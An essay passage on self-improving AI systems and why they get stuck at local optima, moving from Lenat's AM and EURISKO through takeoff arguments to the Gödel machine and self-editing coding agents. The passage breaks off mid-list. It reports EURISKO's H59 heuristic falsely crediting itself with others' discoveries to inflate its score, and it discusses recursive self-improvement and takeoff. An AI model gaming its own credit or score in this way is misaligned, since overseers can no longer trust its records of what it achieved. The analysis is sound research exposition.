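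As Lenat's program AM went on, it found fewer useful concepts. Lenat first thought that it needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, adds that AM had been searching the space of short Lisp programs, and that its early success depended on how compactly Lisp expresses basic mathematics. AM built new concepts out of its earlier finds, so the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small edits that had worked on the short definitions rarely produced anything meaningful when applied to the long ones.

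The number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, there are 125,000 sequences of three symbols and about 98 quadrillion of ten. If useful concepts have short definitions, a search that uses little knowledge of the subject will still find them. By this account, AM's progress made its proposals worse because later concepts needed longer definitions, even though its heuristics never changed.

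In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown also trace much of AM's success to this choice of representation. They ask where the meaning of the discovered concepts lies, since AM only edited code and a person could recognise the result as mathematics. Their explanation predicts that useful finds should become common again if the same edits are once more applied to short, well-chosen pieces. EURISKO provided some evidence for this.

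But the explanation depends on an accurate account of what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) use AM as their example of AI research built around impressive software with unclear theoretical content, and they find its techniques obscure. The published rules didn't match the code one to one. Lenat acknowledged some sloppiness in the write-up and said the program implemented the 243 published heuristics as about 150, some of them very large, because he had merged rules that worked together. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described it.

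If some of AM's power came from undocumented code suited to the early discoveries, AM may have stalled because it had exhausted what Lenat had built in, and longer definitions may have contributed less to its decline. Cyrano, a reimplementation of EURISKO written at MIT in the 1980s, also progressed from set operations to numbers. That makes it less likely that AM's early discoveries depended on a peculiarity of Lenat's code, but it doesn't show why AM stalled.

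The computer scientist Dietterich calls AM a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, writes that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out", but credits Lenat with trying to explain and fix its problems, which few AI researchers did at the time. Both assessments seem fair. Lenat offered a detailed explanation, but he based it on looking back at his own systems, and he admits that this makes his argument circular until someone tests it on new tasks.

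### EURISKO changes its heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts like any other, so one heuristic could examine, edit or create another. In the first attempts, each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, either of which could be more than a page of Lisp. Small edits to such large blocks nearly always produced useless rules, a worse form of the problem AM had.

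Lenat solved the problem by dividing each heuristic into many small parts, each with a specific purpose, such as quickly checking whether the rule might apply or giving the instructions for creating a new concept. The average part shrank from 60 lines of code to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce good heuristics again. This supports the claim that the proposals had been the cause, since the main change was to which heuristics a single edit could produce. It isn't a controlled comparison, because Lenat was developing the rest of the program over the same six years.

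EURISKO could also restrict its own future edits. In one case, it changed a heuristic that required several conditions to hold so that any one of them was enough. The edited heuristic applied much more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of any heuristic. Another banned any change to the main logical connective in any part of a heuristic.

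Most of these bans were far too broad for a lesson drawn from one failure. EURISKO therefore followed each ban only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept one ban and a variant of another. This was a sensible precaution, because a system that always obeys a ban collects no further evidence about the edits the ban rules out and so can never discover that the ban was a mistake.

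Credit also influenced EURISKO's search in a more gradual way. Every heuristic had a number called its Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its record. Other things being equal, EURISKO chose heuristics with higher Worth. General methods such as hill climbing rarely produced anything useful, so their Worth was fairly low. Lenat considers this reasonable because specific rules are usually more efficient. But a general method that seldom succeeds may be what the system needs when its specific rules no longer help.

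### A heuristic that took credit for others' finds

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see at first what made it so good. When they monitored it, they found that after other heuristics produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing.

Suppose ten useful heuristics make ten discoveries each, and an eleventh adds its name to all 100. If the system divides its time in proportion to credited discoveries, it wastes half its time on the eleventh, even though the useful heuristics work as well as before and the test still scores their discoveries correctly. EURISKO's actual rule for choosing heuristics was more complicated, and Lenat doesn't say how much time H59 wasted before he dealt with it.

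The credit rule was at fault because it relied on a record that the heuristics could edit. Adding a check was difficult because they could edit the check as well. Lenat eventually put a small part of EURISKO out of their reach. This solved the problem, but it prevented some possible improvements along with the harmful changes.

Another heuristic was a rule to delete every machine-created heuristic, including itself. By luck, EURISKO deleted that rule among the first, so the remaining heuristics survived.

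### How much of the success was Lenat's?

EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge weapons. EURISKO designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

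EURISKO tested its designs in simulated battles, searching a space of possible fleets that people hadn't explored much. Many of its best ideas were loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Like H59, this design exploited a flaw in the rules. But the goal of the tournament was to win under its rules, so the loophole improved the fleet, whereas H59 only raised its own Worth.

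The program also had a method for cycles, in which fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It treated these as similar to local optima, kept all three designs with slightly reduced Worth, and tried a very different fleet next. Lenat doesn't report how often this helped.

EURISKO and Lenat produced the fleets together. The program used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and Lenat reviewed the results roughly every 12 hours, which suggests about a hundred reviews. He deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credits himself with about 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and says neither could have won alone.

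Lenat's reviews supplied part of the test and part of the credit rule from outside the system. He could remove an overly broad ban or an undeserved Worth before it had much effect on the search. The paper describes no comparison run without his reviews, so we can't tell from the tournament wins whether EURISKO would have kept improving by itself. It did less well in mathematics, where Lenat also tidied up some of the concepts by hand. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of those 11 was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

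## Whether a more capable system can search its way out

Lenat reviewed EURISKO's work about every 12 hours and deleted heuristics he thought were bad. One reply to worries about local optima is that a sufficiently capable system could escape them without such help.

1. Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the changes the search can make.
2. A more capable system can make more kinds of change and assess more of them.
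3. So whenever the system improves, the place where its predecessor got stuck may stop being a local optimum.

The claim about local optima is true by definition. The row of six heights illustrates it, since longer steps let the climber leave the 5. The claim about capable systems is empirical, and most of the argument depends on it. Even if it is true, it shows only that a more capable system may escape, because searching farther helps only if there is something better within range.

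### Reinvested improvements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the feedback behind this argument in two 2008 essays, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*. In his example, an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory uses such an algorithm, it can install the new one and bring a better memory to its next problem. Yudkowsky compared this to compound interest. If an investor spends the returns, total earnings grow in proportion to time, as y = mt. If the investor reinvests them, growth is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, so y grows as e^(mt).

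Yudkowsky doesn't think a system can search its way out at every level of ability. He writes that a newly built AI left to improve itself "would almost immediately flatline", so its programmers have to keep helping it until its improvements are large enough to lead to others. After that he expects it either to stall or to improve very fast, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

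The range in between is wider than he suggests. If growth depends on the square root of y instead, so that dy/dt = m√y, then a system that starts at 1 follows y = (1 + mt/2)², which neither stops nor explodes. A bigger problem here is that none of these equations can describe a local optimum, because y always rises in them. Using them means assuming that a better version is always within reach.

Each time a search gets stuck, it can continue only if its reach is at least the distance to the nearest better candidate. A single gap that is too wide ends the process, however fast the system improved up to then. The number of candidates to check also grows quickly with the width of the gap. For a string of 1,000 binary digits, allowing two flips instead of one multiplies the number of neighbours by about 500, and allowing a third multiplies it by more than 300 again. If every improvement doubles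 the speed at which a system tests candidates, it needs about nine improvements to check all the two-flip changes in the time it once took to check the single flips, and about eight more to do the same for three flips. If it gets stuck before the ninth, the extra speed may not be enough to free it.

This calculation assumes blind search. A system that understands its own code can skip most candidates and test only a few plausible ones. Better judgement about where to search could therefore matter much more than speed, and the argument that a system can escape local optima is strongest for systems with that judgement.

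### A simulation of the argument

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, turns the argument into a small simulation. Each cell of a grid stands for an algorithm, and a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges gives each cell a value. The system's intelligence is the value of its current cell multiplied by a resource factor, which represents outside money or hardware and grows by 0.1 percent per step. At each step the system moves to the best adjacent cell if that is an improvement. It then checks every cell in a box around it and moves to the best one there. The number of cells in the box grows with the square of the system's intelligence, so a better algorithm searches a larger region.

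niplav ran the simulation once on each of 14 grids, which had between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million cells. In nine of the runs, intelligence jumped suddenly at least once after the first step. Four of these had one jump, four had two and one had three. Typically the system sat on one peak until its box grew large enough to include a higher one.

The long stalls end because outside resources grow, not because the system improves itself. While the system sits on a peak, the value of its cell stays the same, so only the outside resources enlarge the box. Over a full run of 2,048 steps, they grow about 7.7 times, which multiplies the number of cells the system can check by about 60. Self-improvement matters after the system moves, when the higher value enlarges the box again and may lead straight to another jump. A system with a fixed supply of computing power would have stayed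 on the first peak that was the highest in its box.

The grids are also small. The smallest is a row of 8,193 cells, and a system with an intelligence of 91 can search practically all of it in one step. Such a search can't get stuck at a local optimum, but nobody can search the space of all programs this way.

The simulation can't test whether better systems are better searchers, because it uses the same number for how good a system is and how well it searches. niplav says the argument might fail here, and adds that the space of programs is nothing like a grid. niplav also notes that the terrain method gives neighbouring cells similar values, whereas most possible algorithms are probably worthless and a few are extremely good. In a later comment, niplav wrote that they "don't really endorse it that much anymore". The simulation is still useful because it states precisely what the argument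 assumes.

### When the way out costs a point

A system's score and its search ability can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a system scores 50 on its test, can try only one edit at a time, and has no single edit that raises its score. One edit would let it try two edits together but would lower its score to 49, perhaps because it adds a planning step that takes time away from the test tasks. A pair of edits would then raise the score to 70.

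| Version | Score | Edits it can combine |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 1 |
| With the planning step | 49 | 2 |
| After a two-edit change | 70 | 2 |

A rule that keeps only improvements rejects the version with the planning step because it scores 49, so the system never reaches 70. That version is only one edit away and is a better searcher that would escape the local optimum at once. Allowing more time or accepting equal scores doesn't help. If the planning step had raised the score to 51, the same rule would have kept it and the system would have gone on to reach 70.

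The argument from growing search ability therefore holds if score and search ability rise together. This is most likely when the test requires the same skills as self-improvement, such as when a system that improves itself by programming is tested on programming. Even then, the score can rise without search ability improving. If all the test tasks are short, for example, a version that commits to its first idea may score higher than one that explores alternatives.

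The argument can also hold if the system selects for search ability as well as score. Suppose it ranks versions by their score plus w points for each edit they can combine. The current version then gets 50 + w and the one with the planning step gets 49 + 2w, so the system accepts the planning step if w is more than 1. But w is difficult to set. At w = 10, the system would accept any version that can combine two edits and scores above 40, even if there were no better version for it to find. In real systems, search ability is also much harder to measure than the number of edits a version can combine. The direct way to measure it is to let each version produce descendants and see how good they become, which takes far more computation than testing the version once.

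A capable system might instead foresee that the loss is worth taking. If the version with the planning step has a chance p of reaching 70 and otherwise stays at 49, switching gains 20p − (1 − p) points on average. This is positive when p is greater than 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the system keeps a copy of the old version, a failure wastes only computing time. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, would switch only after proving that the switch is worthwhile.

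But foresight helps only if the system can act on it. In many self-improving systems, a separate program that the system can't change compares the scores and discards the lower-scoring version. Even if the system understands the value of the planning step, that program will discard the version that scored 49.

A system sometimes escapes a local optimum by accident, because a noisy test can score a weaker version higher. If the score is the number of tasks solved out of 100, with new tasks drawn for each version, the weaker version scores higher about 42 percent of the time. The same noise also leads the system to accept many harmful changes that bring no later gain, so it is a poor substitute for a rule that allows temporary losses.

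### Do capable agents leave dead ends?

There is some evidence that more capable models speed up a search. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. However, a faster search may just reach the same local optimum sooner.

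A more direct test is to give a capable agent a problem on which its early ideas fail and see what it does next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports such a test, using the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate because its data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, but could not look up the answers. They had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of credit for the language model and further credit for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

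| | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Early exploration | Ended after 5 hours, against 42 planned | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 40 percent |
| Authors' grade, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents were good at the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested each one on small or artificial datasets, and moved on to a less ambitious one when the results were weak, so they finished with their weakest. The detector agent eventually argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, which one of the graders called "a huge leap".

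Negative reviews didn't change the agents' direction. Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that was given only the paper and a review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could also have given the question to a fresh copy that had no record of the failed attempts, much like a random restart. They used fresh copies for other jobs but rarely for this one. The personality agent did try a new method near the end, in a nine-hour experiment that failed.

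In the terms used for EURISKO, the main fault was in the proposals. The test kept rejecting the papers, and the agents kept making small changes to them. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable. Still, the agents could have started over but hardly ever did, so having that option did little to widen their search.

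Greater capability helped only partly. In trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents wrote worse papers and failed in the same ways. A later run on the detector question used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in software made for it. This agent improved on the earlier ones by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to develop the one it chose. The earlier agents had stopped with money to spare, so a larger budget alone would not have fixed both problems.

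Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to study the trial runs and improve the software that directed the agents. This comes close to testing the argument, because a stronger model was trying to repair a weaker one's search. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. It had only one attempt at a difficult job, so the result is little evidence of what stronger models could do with many attempts and a good way to compare the results.

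### How much two cases can show

Two research questions and five runs, two of them trials, are too few to establish how often agents get stuck, but they show that an agent can have excellent technical skills and still fail to leave a dead end.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. This may have made them harsher, although the agents' papers also broke the conference's page limit and drew poor reviews from the AI reviewer. The original authors took much longer than six days, and no human team was tested on the agents' schedule, so people with the same deadline might also have settled too early. The task required a paper, so an agent whose ideas had failed couldn't just report that it had found no answer. That may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative claim.

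The cause of the failures is uncertain. Some members of the team blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. The team discloses a possible bias, since its core members include people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan further runs with newer models. Opus 4.8's failure in mid-2026 is weak evidence about how a much more capable successor would perform.

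### Faster progress with people in charge

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research there, drawing on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also concludes that most of the acceleration is likely due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes both conclusions at length. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times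 during the work.

Progress sped up, when it should have slowed if these systems were stuck at a local optimum. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. This is evidence that better models help to find further improvements.

The size of the effect is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, though further automation could make the estimate too low. Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

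The searcher in this case is also a company whose staff use AI. Staff told METR that the models speed up research mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This suggests that people still choose the main directions. When a line of research fails, they can drop it and point the models at another, a step that Kirgis and colleagues' agents rarely took.

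The two findings are therefore compatible, because AI may greatly speed up work towards a well-defined target while people decide when to change the target or the approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress in AI depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested. If most of it comes from steady improvement on measurable tasks, a self-improving system may go a long time before poor judgement about dead ends hinders it much.

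Researchers could test the argument better by giving the same stalled version of a system to models of different strength, with equal budgets and no human guidance, and counting how often each finds an improvement. If stronger models escape more often, and the versions they produce can also escape the next stall, the argument holds for at least that system. Neither the acceleration at Anthropic nor the two research papers can show this, because people were steering the work at Anthropic and the agents in the papers never produced a better version of themselves.

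## The Gödel machine and the claim of no local optima

A self-improving system can safely accept a temporary loss if it can first establish that later gains will outweigh it. The *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber claims in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that such rewrites are globally optimal, with "no local maxima". The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

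### A program that contains its own description

The Gödel machine is a computer with a single lifetime of T steps. It receives inputs from its environment, some of which are rewards, and sends outputs back. Its initial software has two parts that share the computing time. A problem solver interacts with the environment, possibly quite badly. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole software, including itself.

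The criterion is a utility function, typically the expected total reward from the present step t to the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The expectation depends on how the environment reacts, which the designer may not know exactly. The design requires only a set M of probability distributions that includes the true one.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into the initial software. They describe:

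- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the rewards and costs, for example that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward;
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it behaves;
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability;
- the initial software itself;
- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself because it only has to contain the means of reconstructing its text. For example, programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

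The search for a rewrite goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs a *proof technique*, a small program that writes a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of what some part of memory contained at a given time.
2. The technique also writes a second program, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite the software if the machine ran it.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that running switchprog at a given time has higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
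4. If so, and if that time has not yet passed, the machine runs switchprog at that time. Switchprog may replace anything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber uses proofs instead of tests because a change may affect the rest of the machine's only lifetime. A complete test of a single change could take up all the time in which the machine might have used the result, while checking a finished proof is quick.

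Finding the proof can be extremely slow. The initial searcher works in phases, each twice as long as the one before, and gives shorter techniques a larger share of the time. With 50 possible instructions, a technique of n instructions gets a share of about 1/50ⁿ. Suppose a technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. If it is five instructions long, the search takes on the order of 300 billion steps, or about five minutes at a billion steps per second. At ten instructions, the search takes about 3,000 years. The machine could rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but it has to use the original searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

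### Why a switch is never premature

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies to any utility function that the designer can state formally, and assumes that the axioms are consistent. It guarantees that whenever the machine switches, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof concerns the choice the machine has at any moment between running the present switchprog and leaving its software alone. If it leaves the software alone, the searcher, which is part of that software, keeps looking and might switch later. The utility of leaving the software alone therefore includes everything the machine would gain from later rewrites. To prove that switching now is better, the machine must compare the switch with everything the current software would go on to do, including all those later rewrites, even if there are infinitely many.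 Hill climbing, by contrast, compares a neighbour only with the current candidate.

Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite worth 10 and would find one worth 12 in three more steps. These values cover the rest of the machine's life, including any later rewrites.

| Cost of each step | Value of switching now | Value of waiting | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Switch |
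| 0.5 | 10 | 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 | Wait |

The two choices are equally good when the penalty is two thirds per step. A greedy search would take the 10 in both cases, because it compares the rewrite only with the current software.

The machine can switch only if its axioms limit what waiting could yield. Suppose each step reduces utility by 0.5, and M includes one environment in which the search would soon find the rewrite worth 12 and another in which it would find nothing more. The machine can't prove that either switching or waiting is better, because each is worse in one of the environments. It therefore keeps searching, which is its default and needs no proof. If it never finds a rewrite it can prove is better, it never adopts the one worth 10.

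A Gödel machine's utility function covers the whole future, so a temporary loss does not by itself rule out a change. The machine would accept the planning step from the previous section, which loses a point at first, if it could prove from its axioms that the step is likely enough to lead to gains that outweigh the loss and that waiting would not be better.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts a rewrite once the machine has proved that the rewrite is at least as good as waiting. This version can move between equally good programs, like a hill climber that accepts sideways steps on a plateau.

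### Optimal compared with what?

Schmidhuber's theorem compares switching to a rewrite now only with letting the current machine continue its search. This leaves out programs that the machine would never find or never prove useful, so the theorem doesn't show that a rewrite leads to a global optimum in the usual sense.

The outcome therefore depends on the initial searcher. If each step reduces utility by 0.5, a machine that would find the rewrite worth 12 in three steps should wait, because it would end up with 10.5. A machine with a slower searcher that needs 300 steps would end up with −138, so it should take the rewrite worth 10. Both choices are globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, but the machines end up with different software.

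The outcome also depends on whether the axioms are true. The theorem assumes only that they are consistent, but axioms that don't contradict one another can still be false. Suppose each step really reduces utility by 0.5, but an axiom puts the reduction at 1. The machine then proves that switching now yields 10 and waiting yields 9, so it switches, although waiting would have yielded 10.5. Ruling this out requires the stronger assumption that the axioms never lead to a false target theorem.

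Observation doesn't necessarily correct a false axiom. If the machine records an observation that contradicts an axiom, it can prove every target theorem, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble. If an axiom gives an event a probability of 99 percent, the event can fail to occur once without contradicting the axiom.

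A rewrite is optimal only for the given utility function. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's survey of the history of AI, states that rewrites can be globally optimal even when they destroy the proof searcher. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. This prevents it from adopting a function just because it gives large rewards, but does not help if the designer's original function was bad.

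### Standing still for ever

The theorem covers only the switches a machine makes, so it holds trivially for a machine that never proves a target theorem. Such a machine never changes its initial software, however bad that software is. It need not be at a local optimum. Many small edits might improve the software, but the machine can't adopt any without a proof.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. A real machine also has to ignore improvements whose proofs take too much time or memory to find. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem, though he calls these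 examples pathological.

*Rice's theorem* implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, which are all the machine needs. Schmidhuber also points out that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. But even a finite number of cases can be far too many to check one at a time. A hundred yes-or-no inputs can arrive in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different sequences, so the machine needs axioms that let a short proof cover many cases.

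*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of how much such an axiom can contribute. A learner has to identify a rule that adds up certain of the last three binary digits of a whole number and reports whether the sum is odd. The learner knows that the rule has this form but not which digits it uses. The answers for 1, 2 and 4 reveal the digits, so after those three questions the learner can answer correctly for every whole number. The answers for 3, 5 and 6 aren't enough, because two different rules can agree on all three and disagree on 1. Without knowing the form of the rule, the learner couldn't be certain after any number of questions. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this sort of structural information from arbitrary programs.

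Lu also proves that a system can't solve the *halting problem* for programs with the same resources as its own, however often it revises itself. Solving it means determining, for every such program, whether the program ever stops. Lu stresses that this puts no upper limit on practical improvement. For example, a system could answer more and more questions quickly by continuing to add to a table of stored answers.

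How often a Gödel machine would improve itself depends on how many useful rewrites have proofs it can find. In Schmidhuber's easiest example, the machine starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. If that maximum is one point per press, the machine loses a point with every step of delay and no later rewrite can recover it, so there is a short proof that the machine should start pressing now.

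Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than complete ones. He imagines a machine that controls an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The machine might prove, without first working out the best route, that the agent should leave at once. This seems plausible as long as the axioms cover the fridge, the shops and the harm of going hungry.

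Nobody has axioms for a coding agent comparable to those of the Gödel machine. Such axioms would have to describe which tasks people will give the agent and how its language model will respond to an edited instruction. An edit might clearly raise the agent's score on several hundred test tasks even though nobody could find a proof that it is useful.

Schmidhuber answers that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, his 2006 overview of the field, similarly claims that humans won't find a provably useful rewrite if none exists. This last claim is true by definition, but people often improve software without proofs, by trying a change, measuring the result and accepting some risk of being wrong.

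Schmidhuber had worked on a method of this kind, the *success-story algorithm*. It lets a system modify itself and periodically undoes the changes that haven't been followed by faster reward. The algorithm doesn't guarantee optimality, but he reports that learners using it solved a complex task. In 2006, he reported that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

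Schmidhuber expects many rewrites to keep the proof searcher in some form. The new software will then rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, so proving that the new software is good may require proving that these later rewrites will be good too. The old software can't check them one by one, because it would first have to find all of its successor's proofs. It needs a general guarantee that whatever its successor proves is true.

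Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call the difficulty of getting this guarantee the *Löbian obstacle*. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which produces a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which holds for any set of axioms A that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. For every statement φ:

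if A proves "if A proves φ, then φ is true", then A proves φ.

In other words, A can prove that its own proof of φ would be reliable only if it can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency. Suppose A proves "if A proves φ, then φ is true", and add the axiom "φ is false". The enlarged set proves that A doesn't prove φ. But A fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged set has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts A, which means A proves φ.

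For a Gödel machine, φ might be the statement that a particular rewrite, which its successor will consider next year, is an improvement. The machine hasn't proved φ, so it can't prove that φ would be true if a successor with the same axioms proved it. The machine could instead give its successor weaker axioms, since it can use strong axioms to prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But each generation would then have weaker axioms than the one before.

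Whether the obstacle affects a rewrite depends on where the rewrite's benefit comes from. It doesn't affect the switch to pressing the lever, because the new software needs no further proofs. It does seem to affect a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which Schmidhuber suggests may be easy to prove useful. A faster searcher leads to later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. Löb's theorem blocks the obvious argument that they will be good, which is that the machine will have proved them so.

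Some faster searchers may avoid the problem. Suppose the new searcher finds the same proofs at the same times using half the computing time, and the problem solver gets the time saved. The machine then makes roughly the same later rewrites whether it switches or not, so their value largely cancels out when the two options are compared. The problem is more serious when a rewrite is meant to find further rewrites sooner, which is how self-improvement is supposed to compound.

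Schmidhuber considers whether later changes could be destructive. He answers that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes it affects. This correctly describes what the proof has to establish, but it gives no reason to think that such a proof exists. The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't refute the Global Optimality Theorem, but it does make the machine more likely never to change at all. Schmidhuber can assume that the axioms are consistent when he reasons about the machine from outside, but the machine can't prove their consistency from those axioms.

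Researchers have since looked for ways around this obstacle. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a follow-up by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about future versions more intelligent than itself. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

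A standard Gödel machine also maximises expected utility, but it still faces the obstacle because it needs a strict proof that one expected value is higher than another. Schmidhuber briefly describes a version for unreliable hardware in which every theorem holds only with some probability. That version may be closer to what Demski and colleagues study, but its guarantee of optimality would presumably also hold only with some probability.

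Proofs may be more practical for a smaller purpose. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes attaching a proof to each change a system makes to itself, so that people can still prove properties of the whole system while it changes. One such property might be that the system never deletes a user's files. Proving this for an edit doesn't require predicting all future rewards or everything that further search would find. But it doesn't keep the system out of a local optimum, because a safe edit may not be an improvement. To find improvements, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, two designs for self-editing coding agents, use tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs.

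## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In most self-improving coding agents, the language model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits only the program that supplies the model's instructions, tools and working routine. Each new version receives a score on a benchmark of programming tasks, which, unlike a proof, measures only how the version performs now. A rule then determines which version to edit next.

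The design assumes that an agent which solves more programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. If that is wrong, the rule for choosing which version to edit next matters a great deal. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) always edits the best-scoring version so far, much like a hill climber. Other systems sometimes return to a lower-scoring version.

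### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a search guided by tests may get stuck in a local optimum, so their search keeps an archive of agents. The archive starts with one simple agent, and the search repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
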